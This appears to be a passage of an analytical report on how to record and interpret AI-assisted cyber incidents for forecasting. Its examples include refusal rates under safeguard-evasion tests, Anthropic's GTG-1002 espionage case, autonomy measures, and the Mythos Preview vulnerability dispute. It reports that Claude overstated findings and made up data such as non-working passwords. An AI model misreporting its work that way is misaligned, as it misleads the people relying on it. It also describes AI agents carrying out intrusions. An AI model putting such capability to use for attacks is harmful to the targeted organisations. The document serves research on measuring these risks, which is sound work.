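A forecaster also cannot use a refusal rate to convert one kind of result into the other. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Multiplying Zero Energy's 100% success rate by 8.5% would be wrong, because a long attack needs many requests, which makes at least one refusal more likely, but an attacker can also try again. OpenAI separately applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it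 considers high-risk, and a test of single requests may not capture the effect of these measures.

The record should list each safeguard and its state, because "safeguards off" is too vague. A developer may have turned off a separate filter but left the model's refusal training in place, or trained the refusals away but kept the monitoring.

### The model or the system around it

People who study AI hacking disagree about whether a success is due mainly to the model or to the system around it. Fort argues for the system in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells a system that finds and repairs software weaknesses and can use models from several makers. AISLE took weaknesses that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, extracted the relevant code and showed it to eight smaller, cheaper models. All eight spotted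 the flagship weakness, but only one model gave a complete account of a subtler one.

Selecting the relevant code in advance removed much of the work. An agent that searches a large program has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of thousands of files deserve attention, and Fort acknowledges that the tests did not show the small models doing this on their own. In a follow-up test, AISLE showed six of the models both the faulty code and the repaired code, three times each. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but three also flagged the repaired code every time, so those three models' warnings could not be used to tell whether the weakness was there. Fort argues that this is why a good system, which checks and filters the answers, matters so much.

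Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in turning a known weakness into a working attack, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It considers the advance in finding weaknesses less clear. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found just one more weakness, of low severity. AISLE's argument is therefore fairly persuasive for finding weaknesses but much less so for exploiting them.

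Studies outside security confirm that scaffolds can greatly affect performance. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran the same models in different scaffolds on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses a public leaderboard for software repair. Scores varied by a median of 15.6 points when the same model ran in different scaffolds, and by 12.0 points when different models ran in the same scaffold. Some of this variation is noise, since repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

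The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) has the best counterexample. On software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. Replacing the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised the score in the small scaffold by 24 points. An elaborate scaffold may therefore add almost nothing to a strong model. Both scaffolds worked well, though, so the comparison doesn't rule out harm from a badly designed one.

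Often the credit for a success can't be divided between the model and the scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the same model works differently in different scaffolds. Opus 4.5 examined images in 3% of cases with one scaffold and 62% with another. Suppose that an old model succeeds at 10% of tasks with a plain scaffold and 15% with an elaborate one, while a new model succeeds at 20% and 60%. The elaborate scaffold adds 5 points to the old model and 40 to the new. Most of the new system's success depends on combining the new model with the elaborate scaffold, so it can't be credited to either alone.

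It helps a forecaster to know which parts of the system someone else would need to repeat the success. If the scaffold was off the shelf, anyone with access to the model could try right away. If experts spent months building it, repeats will be rarer until somebody publishes a similar one or a new model can succeed without it. The report should therefore name every off-the-shelf part with its version and maker, and describe what each bespoke part did. Most importantly, it should say whether any bespoke part contained knowledge of the target, such as which file to examine, or checked the model's answers.

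The name of the scaffold's maker matters because an off-the-shelf scaffold may suit some models better than others. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent software than in the benchmark's general scaffold, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model to use its software. The comparison covered only ten scenarios. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and not crediting a model with an advantage that appears in only one. For an incident, even two extra tests would help, one with the same model in a plain scaffold and one with an older model in the original scaffold.

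The record should also distinguish the tools people supplied from those the agent made. Constantin reports that in Zero Energy the models built or repaired some of their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Such a tool is part of what the model achieved, and the next user will not need an expert to write it.

### Secret values

Developers will want to withhold some of these values. A narrow range is often enough. On AISI's illustrative curve, where each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 points, a reported budget of "between 25 and 50 million tokens" leaves about 5 points of uncertainty about the success rate. "Between 2 and 50 million" leaves about 25 points, and "under 50 million" sets no lower limit.

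For a secret model, the developer can give a comparison with a named public model, but it has to specify the test, the budget and the scaffold. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, so "comparable to Opus 4.6" would be accurate only for the short tasks. A useful entry would read "Unreleased model; completed 2 to 4 more steps than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, in the same scaffold, with 100 million tokens." Ruling out a model is less informative. OpenAI's statement that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face" excludes one candidate but does not indicate how capable the internal model was.

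Writing "withheld", "not recorded" or "none" is better than leaving a field blank, because readers can't tell from a blank whether the value is secret, unknown or zero. An investigator can ask the developer for a withheld token count, but can only estimate an unrecorded one from the running time or the bill.

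## Measuring how much the AI did without people

Even a complete record of the system doesn't show how much of the work people did. The best-known estimate of this is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company caught a group using Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

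People chose the targets and built the software framework that split the work into tasks and passed them to Claude. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, sorted stolen data and documented what it had done. People had to approve the move from surveying systems to breaking into them, the use of stolen passwords to get further, and the final choice of data to take. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, and most of its own programming was to connect them to Claude.

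Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Anthropic has given similar splits between Claude and people for four different totals. The full report says Claude did 80 to 90% of "tactical work" and people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". The shorter web version gives Claude's share as 80 to 90% of the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out this discrepancy. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier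 Red Team, gave Congress the figure as 80 to 90% of the human tasks that an attack requires.

These totals can differ greatly. Choosing a target is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work, so Claude could have done all the tactical work while people made every important choice. Building the framework took effort too, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its "total effort" includes that work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the framework the hardest part of the system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

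Anthropic doesn't show its calculation either. It inferred the share from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity. Several requests per second is good evidence that software was sending them, but it doesn't show who decided what to do. Anthropic's web version first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* had already repeated the original figure.

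Two examples in the full report allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the combined time was therefore between 86% and 99%. But an hour of Claude's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, and neither example includes the work of building the framework.

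Anthropic's count of human decisions has the same problem. In the web version, Anthropic reports "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". With 30 organisations, that could mean as many as 180 decisions if a campaign is the operation against one organisation, or about six if it is the whole operation. In the full report, operators start "campaigns" by entering a target, which favours the larger number.

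An AI can also perform 90% of the actions in a project without being unusually autonomous. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 ordinary Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction from a person led to about 10 actions by Claude. If an instruction counts as one action, Claude performed 10 of every 11 actions, or 91%.

### The critics and the reply

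Many security specialists found Anthropic's report thin. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from, so that other organisations can check whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic published none. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques, which defenders could already detect. An offensive-security specialist quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report.

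Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. He treats the 90% as a success rate, but Claude could have done 90% of the work and done much of it badly, which is roughly what Anthropic describes.

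Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise said that hype is good for business. Anthropic stands to gain if readers think its model is powerful, but LeCun's employer also had an interest, since it gave away open-weight models. A purely promotional report would probably have left out the made-up passwords and the small number of successes.

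The best reply is that the indicators defenders use differ from evidence of capability. A list of the attackers' computers helps a bank search its records, but it wouldn't show whether Claude or a person chose the next step. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, adds that the innovation was the framework, so the use of open-source tools is unsurprising. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, likewise says in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the attacks were trivial and that what was new was how much of the sequence the AI ran itself.

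Anthropic staff later made a similar case with more data. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, and some accounts they rated low-risk used more than 30. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score because it used an agent to link the stages of an attack, something the catalogue doesn't list. The score includes their own judgement of how much the model contributed, so it isn't independent confirmation.

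I find no equally good reply to the request for logs.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed what was missing: which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model hallucinated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Forecasters need all of this information. Indicators of compromise would also have let outsiders confirm that the intrusions took place.

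A forecaster would also want separate figures for the successful intrusions. Suppose that 26 failed attacks involved 1,000 actions each, 95% of them by Claude, and that four successful ones involved 1,500 each, 60% of them by Claude. Claude's overall share would be 88%, even though people performed 40% of the actions in the successful attacks.

### One log, three headlines

Suppose that a criminal gang uses an AI agent to steal customer records from an insurer, and that investigators recover this log:

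| Stage | Actions by AI | Actions by people | Human hours | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0 | 60 | 2.5 | Chose the insurer |
| Survey of the network | 900 | 20 | 0.5 | Approved breaking in |
| Breaking in | 300 | 50 | 1.5 | Rejected a false finding and sent the agent back |
| Moving through the network | 350 | 20 | 0.5 | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Theft of records | 250 | 50 | 1.0 | Approved the list of records to take |
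| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 6.0 | Five decisions |

The investigators estimate that an expert would have needed 40 hours to do the job alone. They also conclude that the operation would have stopped at each of the five points without a person's decision. The log then supports three summaries:

AI share of actions = 1 − 200/2,000 = 90%

Human labour saved = 1 − 6/40 = 85%

Human decision points = 5

A journalist could accurately call the operation "90% autonomous", a vendor "85% labour-saving", and a sceptic "dependent on people at five points". These descriptions lead to different forecasts. If labour is the gang's main constraint, an 85% saving lets it rob six or seven insurers in the time one used to take. But because the agent needed people at five points, it has not shown that it can rob even one insurer by itself.

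### How each measure can mislead

The share of actions is the easiest measure to inflate, because someone has to decide what counts as one action. If the insurer's log recorded each of the 900 survey actions as ten separate checks, the AI's share would rise from 90% to 98% even though the same work was done. The share can also rise because the person is more skilled. In Anthropic's study of ordinary sessions, an instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions and one from an expert about 12. If each instruction counts as one action by the person, Claude's share is 83% with novices and 92% with experts, even though the experts contribute more.

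Human decision points are more informative, but only if the report describes what each decision involved. A simple script could replace a gang member who approves every request. Rejecting the false finding took knowledge that the agent lacked, so it is better evidence of a limit on the agent's ability. Operators can also reduce the number of decision points by giving one broad approval at the start, or increase it out of caution. Anthropic doesn't report how often people refused a request or corrected Claude in the GTG-1002 case, so a reader can't tell how many of the approvals mattered.

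Even a correct count of approvals can misrepresent how closely people were watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A developer's logs may also not include checks that people make on the agent's work elsewhere.

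The longest unattended stretch is the longest time the agent worked without human input. Anthropic took a similar measurement, timing how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that greater model ability was not the only cause.

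A report should also state how long an expert would have taken to do what the agent achieved, because a longer stretch does not necessarily mean a better agent. An agent can be idle for part of the time, and a better one may finish sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved AISI's Zero Energy network much faster than GPT-6 Astra did. METR's time horizons use expert time, which is why METR could credit Claude Opus 4.5 with tasks that take experts nearly five hours while almost all real turns lasted under an hour.

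Labour saved depends on an estimate of how long people would have taken, and anyone who wants a more impressive figure can choose a slow worker for comparison. It also depends on how the report treats set-up. If the gang spent 80 hours building its framework and used it on n targets, the saving per target is

1 − (6 + 80/n)/40

With one target, the gang did more than twice as much work as an expert would have needed. With ten targets it did 65% less work than an expert would have, and with thirty it did 78% less. Klein estimated that GTG-1002's work would have taken a team of about ten, but Anthropic didn't report the number of operators. Using one operator would have reduced the labor by 90%, and using five would have reduced it by 50%, before counting the work that went into the framework.

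Forecasts about AI systems acting against everyone's wishes depend most on who chose the goal and the targets. GTG-1002's operators chose both, so the incident is evidence about misuse but hardly any evidence that Claude would start such an operation. Sometimes it is less clear who chose the targets, for example if a person supplies a list of 1,000 companies and the agent picks 30. In Anthropic's study of ordinary sessions, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to Claude or the user. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. An investigator could do the same with an incident log and have a second person check the result.

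### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed many scales that would replace these measures with a single level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from lowest autonomy to highest: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A weak agent can run unattended on a simple task, while a very capable one may have to consult its user before every action.

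Other scales measure different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars, and the lowest level is a system that can do a single automated task. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how much control people give up. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) includes a comparison of scales, whose level numbers can be confusing. On one scale, level 4 means the AI acts first and informs a person afterwards, while on METR's it means the AI can do tasks that take a day.

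Scales of this kind mix permission with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead rates what an agent can do separately from the autonomy an organisation allows it.

A single level is too coarse for forecasting. The gang's agent and GTG-1002's would both fall mainly under Feng and colleagues' "approver" level, as would an agent that asks for approval every 30 seconds. The level also describes how the agent was designed to operate, but an incident may have happened because the agent exceeded its design. The roles are still useful for labeling individual stages. In the gang's log, people were observers for most of the survey and approvers before the break-in.

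### Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes autonomy better than the GTG-1002 report did but gives fewer measurements of it. In the least autonomous operations, people used Claude as a programming assistant. In more autonomous ones, Claude carried out the operation while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision. Anthropic adds that people still kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

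The report also separates autonomy from harm. People directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions, so a forecaster shouldn't take the damage as a sign of how independently the AI worked.

But Anthropic sets no thresholds between these levels and gives no systematic counts of human decisions or hours. In one case, criminals took login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". Anthropic doesn't explain how it judged this. It also concludes that AI's role in hacking has become more autonomous, but readers can't check the trend because Anthropic gives no figure comparable to the 2025 figure of 80 to 90%.

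A person made the targeting decisions for one suspected Russian espionage group, while scheduled jobs kept collecting data from victims' accounts with no human involvement. A single autonomy rating for the whole group would hide that difference, so it is better to rate each activity separately.

### Agents that take instructions from other agents

In some of the operations in the 2026 report, a lead agent divided the work among many subagents, and agents also directed other agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. That definition is reasonable for designing software, but it could mislead a forecaster, because a subagent that asks its lead agent to approve every step would count as having little autonomy even if no person had looked at the system for a week.

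Investigators should trace each instruction back to its source. Suppose a person gives one order to a lead agent, which then sends 100 messages to 20 subagents. If the log stores all of these as "user" messages, a careless analyst will count 101 human instructions when there was one. Investigators should also distinguish the agents' total working time from the time the system ran unattended. Twenty subagents working in parallel for three hours do 60 agent-hours of work, but the system has been unattended for only three hours. If the lead agent catches a subagent's false finding, the report should count the correction towards the ability of the whole system, not as a human decision.

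### A minimum set of measures

Four measures would give a forecaster most of the useful information: who chose the goal and targets, the points where humans made decisions, sorted by kind, the longest stretch the agent ran unattended and what it achieved in that time, and the hours people worked, including set-up. The share of actions the AI performed is worth adding only if the report defines what counts as an action. The table compares these measures for the gang with what Anthropic published about GTG-1002, assuming that the gang's framework took 80 hours to build and that its agent's longest unattended stretch was seven hours.

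| Measure | The gang's log | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and targets | People chose both | People chose both |
| Human decision points | One choice of target, three approvals, one correction | "Perhaps 4-6" per campaign; corrections not counted |
| Longest unattended stretch | 7 hours of surveying, worth about 10 expert hours | Not given |
| Human hours | 6, plus 80 to build the framework; an expert would need 40 | Not given; work for a team of about ten, according to Klein |
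| Share of actions | 90% of logged commands and messages | 80 to 90% of "tactical work", undefined |

The report should also describe the skill of the people involved. Five decisions by an experienced hacker and five by a teenager following the agent's suggestions would look identical in this table, but only the teenager's success would suggest that many more people could soon do the same.

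## Stating what was new and how hard it was

A forecaster can know how much of the work an AI did without knowing whether the work was an advance. Reports usually signal an advance with a word such as "novel", "first" or "unprecedented", and each of these can mean at least four things.

### Four senses of "novel"

An act is new to the world if no person or machine had done it before. It can be new for AI even if people have done it for years. It can be new for a class of models, such as models anyone can download. Or it may only have surprised the people running the system.

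| Sense | Evidence that a report needs | Forecast that it should move |
|---|---|---|
| New to the world | A specialist's search of earlier work by people and AI | Whether AI will outdo the best people |
| New for any AI | A comparison with the best earlier systems, given the same help | When leading models will reach a given ability |
| New for this class of model | A comparison with earlier models of the class | How soon many more people will have the ability |
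| Unexpected by those running it | What they had predicted, in writing | How far to trust their next prediction |

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 involves several of these. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because that weakness was new to the world, the model can't have remembered it from its training data. But finding old weaknesses is an established human skill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. As Epoch AI notes, though, Mozilla also said the model had not found entirely new classes of weakness.

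The announcement is less clear about how much these abilities surprised Anthropic. The company had not explicitly trained the model for them, and a month earlier it had written that the previous model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them. But that statement described the old model, and without a written prediction for the new one, nobody outside the company can tell how surprised its staff were.

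Critics of the announcement also confuse different senses of "new". Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* argues that the capabilities are already available to everyone, but its evidence includes cases where public models only got "meaningful traction" on a finding. The complete result could still be new for any AI even if an older model had made partial progress.

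Confusing "new for any AI" with "new for this class of model" can make a forecaster count one advance twice. AISI found the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable on hacking tasks to a closed model released five months earlier, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests. When an open-weight model first does something, a closed model has probably done it already. The event should change forecasts of how fast the ability spreads but hardly affect forecasts about the leading models.

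### A scale for cyber incidents

A four-level scale can describe what was new in a cyber incident without revealing how anyone carried it out. The last column applies the scale to payment fraud.

| Level | Cyber incident | Payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known weakness, public method | Known gap in a company's checks, familiar trick |
| 2 | Known weakness, new method | Known gap, new trick |
| 3 | Previously unknown weakness | Gap that nobody had noticed |
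| 4 | New combination over many steps | Several small gaps that let a false payment through only when combined |

In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached level 3 by using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. In separate incidents, Claude models needed only weak passwords, which is level 1.

Mythos Preview's test results cover the other levels. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known weaknesses in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them, which is level 2. In nearly a dozen other cases, it combined two, three or four weaknesses to take full control of a Linux machine, which is level 4.

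The levels rank how new the ingredients were, but work with newer ingredients can be easier. An expert may find an unknown weakness in neglected software in an afternoon, while developing a reliable attack on a known weakness in a modern browser may take weeks.

Severity also needs its own entry, because a model that finds an unknown weakness but can only crash the program is at level 3 for novelty and close to the bottom for severity. Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can cause on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. In one run on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each got past the second tier once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier on ten separate targets.

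The scale carries over to fraud fairly well. Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds discovers that two subsidiaries each assume the other has checked the large ones, and exploits this gap. If nobody had noticed the gap before, the incident is level 3, but this is hard to prove. Investigators can look up known software weaknesses in public catalogues, but companies rarely publish the holes in their payment checks. "Previously unknown" will often mean only "unknown to this company", and investigators should make that clear in the report. Success is also harder to interpret. A program usually crashes again under the same conditions, whereas a false refund may have gone through because a clerk was tired that day.

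### Measuring difficulty

The most useful measure of difficulty is how long an expert would need to do the same job from the same starting point. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote some attacks in hours that professional testers estimated would have taken them weeks. Total expert time across many tasks is less informative. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. That is at least a 17-fold gain in speed, but a year of testing could consist of one extremely hard problem or 500 easy ones. A report should give the expert time for the hardest single step as well as the total.

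Experts should estimate the difficulty before they see the answer, if possible. One of Mythos Preview's best-known finds was a memory error in the operating system FreeBSD that people had overlooked for 17 years, yet Anthropic calls it relatively straightforward to explain. Anyone who estimates the difficulty after reading the explanation will probably guess too low.

The second measure is how well the target was defended. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether models can turn known weaknesses into attacks, but ExploitBench leaves the standard protections on and ExploitGym turns them off. Stating that all defences were on can still mislead. Anthropic attacked fully hardened systems, but the protections that would normally have stopped the FreeBSD attack happened not to cover the faulty code. On Linux, Mythos Preview found several weaknesses that an outsider could trigger over a network,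 but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. A report should list the defences the AI actually had to defeat.

The retrospective should also include a counterfactual test of whether an older model, a smaller model or an ordinary tool could have done the same. For example, Mythos Preview found a weakness from 2010 in the video software FFmpeg. It wasn't very dangerous, but human reviewers had missed it, and so had automated tests in which developers had for years fed FFmpeg huge numbers of random files to see what breaks it. Comparing models fairly is harder, because the older model needs the same information, tools and number of tries, and its false alarms have to count against it.

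### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran one counterfactual test itself. Opus 4.6 had found a set of weaknesses in Firefox but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. If both models had the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview's success rate was about 90 times as high.

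AISLE tested whether small models could find weaknesses, and gave them a lot of help. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD weakness, but Fort had given them the one faulty function, told them that it handled network data and pointed out which value came from outside. For OpenBSD, the prompt named the kind of arithmetic to check. Fort accepts that the scores are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a search without such hints.

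The chance of finding a weakness is roughly a product:

P(find) = P(examine the right code) × P(recognise the weakness, given the right code)

AISLE chose the code, which set the first factor, the chance of reaching the right code, to 1. A model that recognises a weakness 90% of the time when it sees the right code, but reaches that code in only 1 of 100 searches, will find the weakness in 0.9% of searches.

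False alarms weaken the comparison further. In AISLE's follow-up test, the six models wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD code in 12 of 18 tries. They had flagged the faulty code every time, so a warning was only 1.5 times as likely on faulty code as on repaired code (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (12/18) = 1.5). If the models flagged sound code as often in a search of 1,000 functions with one real weakness, they would produce about 666 false alarms. Repaired code looks almost the same as faulty code, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may well be lower.

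Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed most of the help. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, asked five models to find the weakness in a whole file. Each model had eight tries at each of the two weaknesses, and none of the 80 tries produced a fully correct answer. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD weakness in all eight of its tries with the whole file, but identified at least two of the weakness's three elements in all eight tries when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function.

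Eight tries are not many, though. A model that finds a weakness once in 20 tries has about a two-in-three chance of missing it in all eight. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but Anthropic points out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

In response, AISLE built a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model, so no one chooses which code to check. In Fort's *System Over Model*, six models in this scanner detected the FreeBSD weakness in 13 of 18 tries and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18, a likelihood ratio of 13. For the three models that were also in the earlier test of faulty and repaired code, the ratio rose from 2.25 to 6. These two ratios are rough, since each rests on only nine tries per version of the code, but they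 support Fort's view that the system around a model matters.

Here are the tests on the FreeBSD weakness, in order of how much searching was left to the AI:

| What the AI received | Who took the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty function and an explanation of its role | Eight small models (Fort) | All eight spotted it |
| Faulty function | Three leading closed models (Semgrep) | Main finding in 24 of 24 tries |
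| Whole file | The same three models (Semgrep) | Main finding in 2 of 24 tries |
| Whole file, with an AI-written briefing and repeated checks | Six models (Fort) | Detected in 13 of 18 tries |
| Hundreds of files | Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | Found it and built a working attack within hours |

AISLE also ran its scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic checks, and the company's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one as a real, unfixed bug. So cheap models, with people reviewing the results, found a previously unknown bug. But AISLE had written the scanner's instructions with memory errors in mind, the class that includes the FreeBSD weakness, and it does not claim to have found the subtler OpenBSD weakness this way.

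Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, provides better evidence that discovery didn't depend on Mythos Preview. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes pointing a purpose-built scaffold at that code. Sonnet 4.6 identified the weakness, but Provos had to steer Opus 4.6 by hand to confirm it. After improvements to the scaffold, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an unknown, 18-year-old weakness in a different, widely used piece of software without manual steering. A smaller model couldn't operate the scaffold at all. By the summer of 2026, a fairly strong open-weight model could reach level 3 if an expert had built the system around it.

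The two sides also disagree about what the result on curl means, where Mythos Preview found a single minor weakness. The LessWrong review *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* suggests that such well-tested software may have had little left to find. Fort replied in the comments that AISLE's system later found six more weaknesses in the corrected version, so there was evidently more to find. But AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025 and was using its full product, so the result compares two systems and can't show how much of the difference is due to the model.

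Rankings can reverse for a narrow class of weakness. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 at detecting one kind of web flaw, and an older Claude model found 69% more. Semgrep graded Mythos differently from the other models, and Mythos was searching for many kinds of flaw at once, so its exact rank is unreliable.

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure building attacks, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about three, though their 90% intervals overlap. Individual tests separate the two models more clearly. On ExploitBench, according to the LessWrong review, Mythos Preview gained full control through 16 to 18 of 41 known browser weaknesses and GPT-5.5 through one or two. The best models scored near the maximum on every benchmark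 Epoch AI had for finding weaknesses. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage there is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which weaknesses are serious.

Anthropic therefore has a good case that building difficult attacks reliably and without human help was new for any AI in April 2026. The claim depends on the absence of human help, because a security firm had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD weakness with human guidance. Anthropic has much less of a case that finding such weaknesses was new. That spring, a forecaster should have sharply raised estimates of how well AI could build attacks on its own, and should already have expected cheaper models to find many serious weaknesses.

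### The Binance theft

Sometimes an incident involves AI, but little of its difficulty comes from the AI. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. US authorities blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. By the next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) had relayed a warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking, though Binance had not yet explained what had happened.

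Other commentators inferred from the thieves' skill that they had used AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, accepts that there was no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but takes its speed as a sign that the thieves were using AI to improve their methods. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, in the Korean column *Record Withdrawal of 8.4 Trillion Won: Was AI Used?* (2026, title translated), says AI tools were likely used because the victim was one of the world's best exchanges. The Miami Herald reported that an investigator at TRM Labs had reasoned similarly about two cryptocurrency thefts in April.

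This inference is weak because skilled people also carry out difficult thefts. Suppose a theft this fast is 80% likely if the thieves used AI and 60% likely if they didn't. A forecaster who began at even odds that they used AI should move only to 57%. Ordinary software can also explain much of the speed. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, cites an estimate that the thieves moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which a simple script could do.

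Binance's postmortem, published on 3 November, describes a campaign that began in June and combined fake job interviews, malicious downloads and a compromised internal AI tool, among other techniques. Greig notes that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years. Binance had stopped 57 attempts in 2026.

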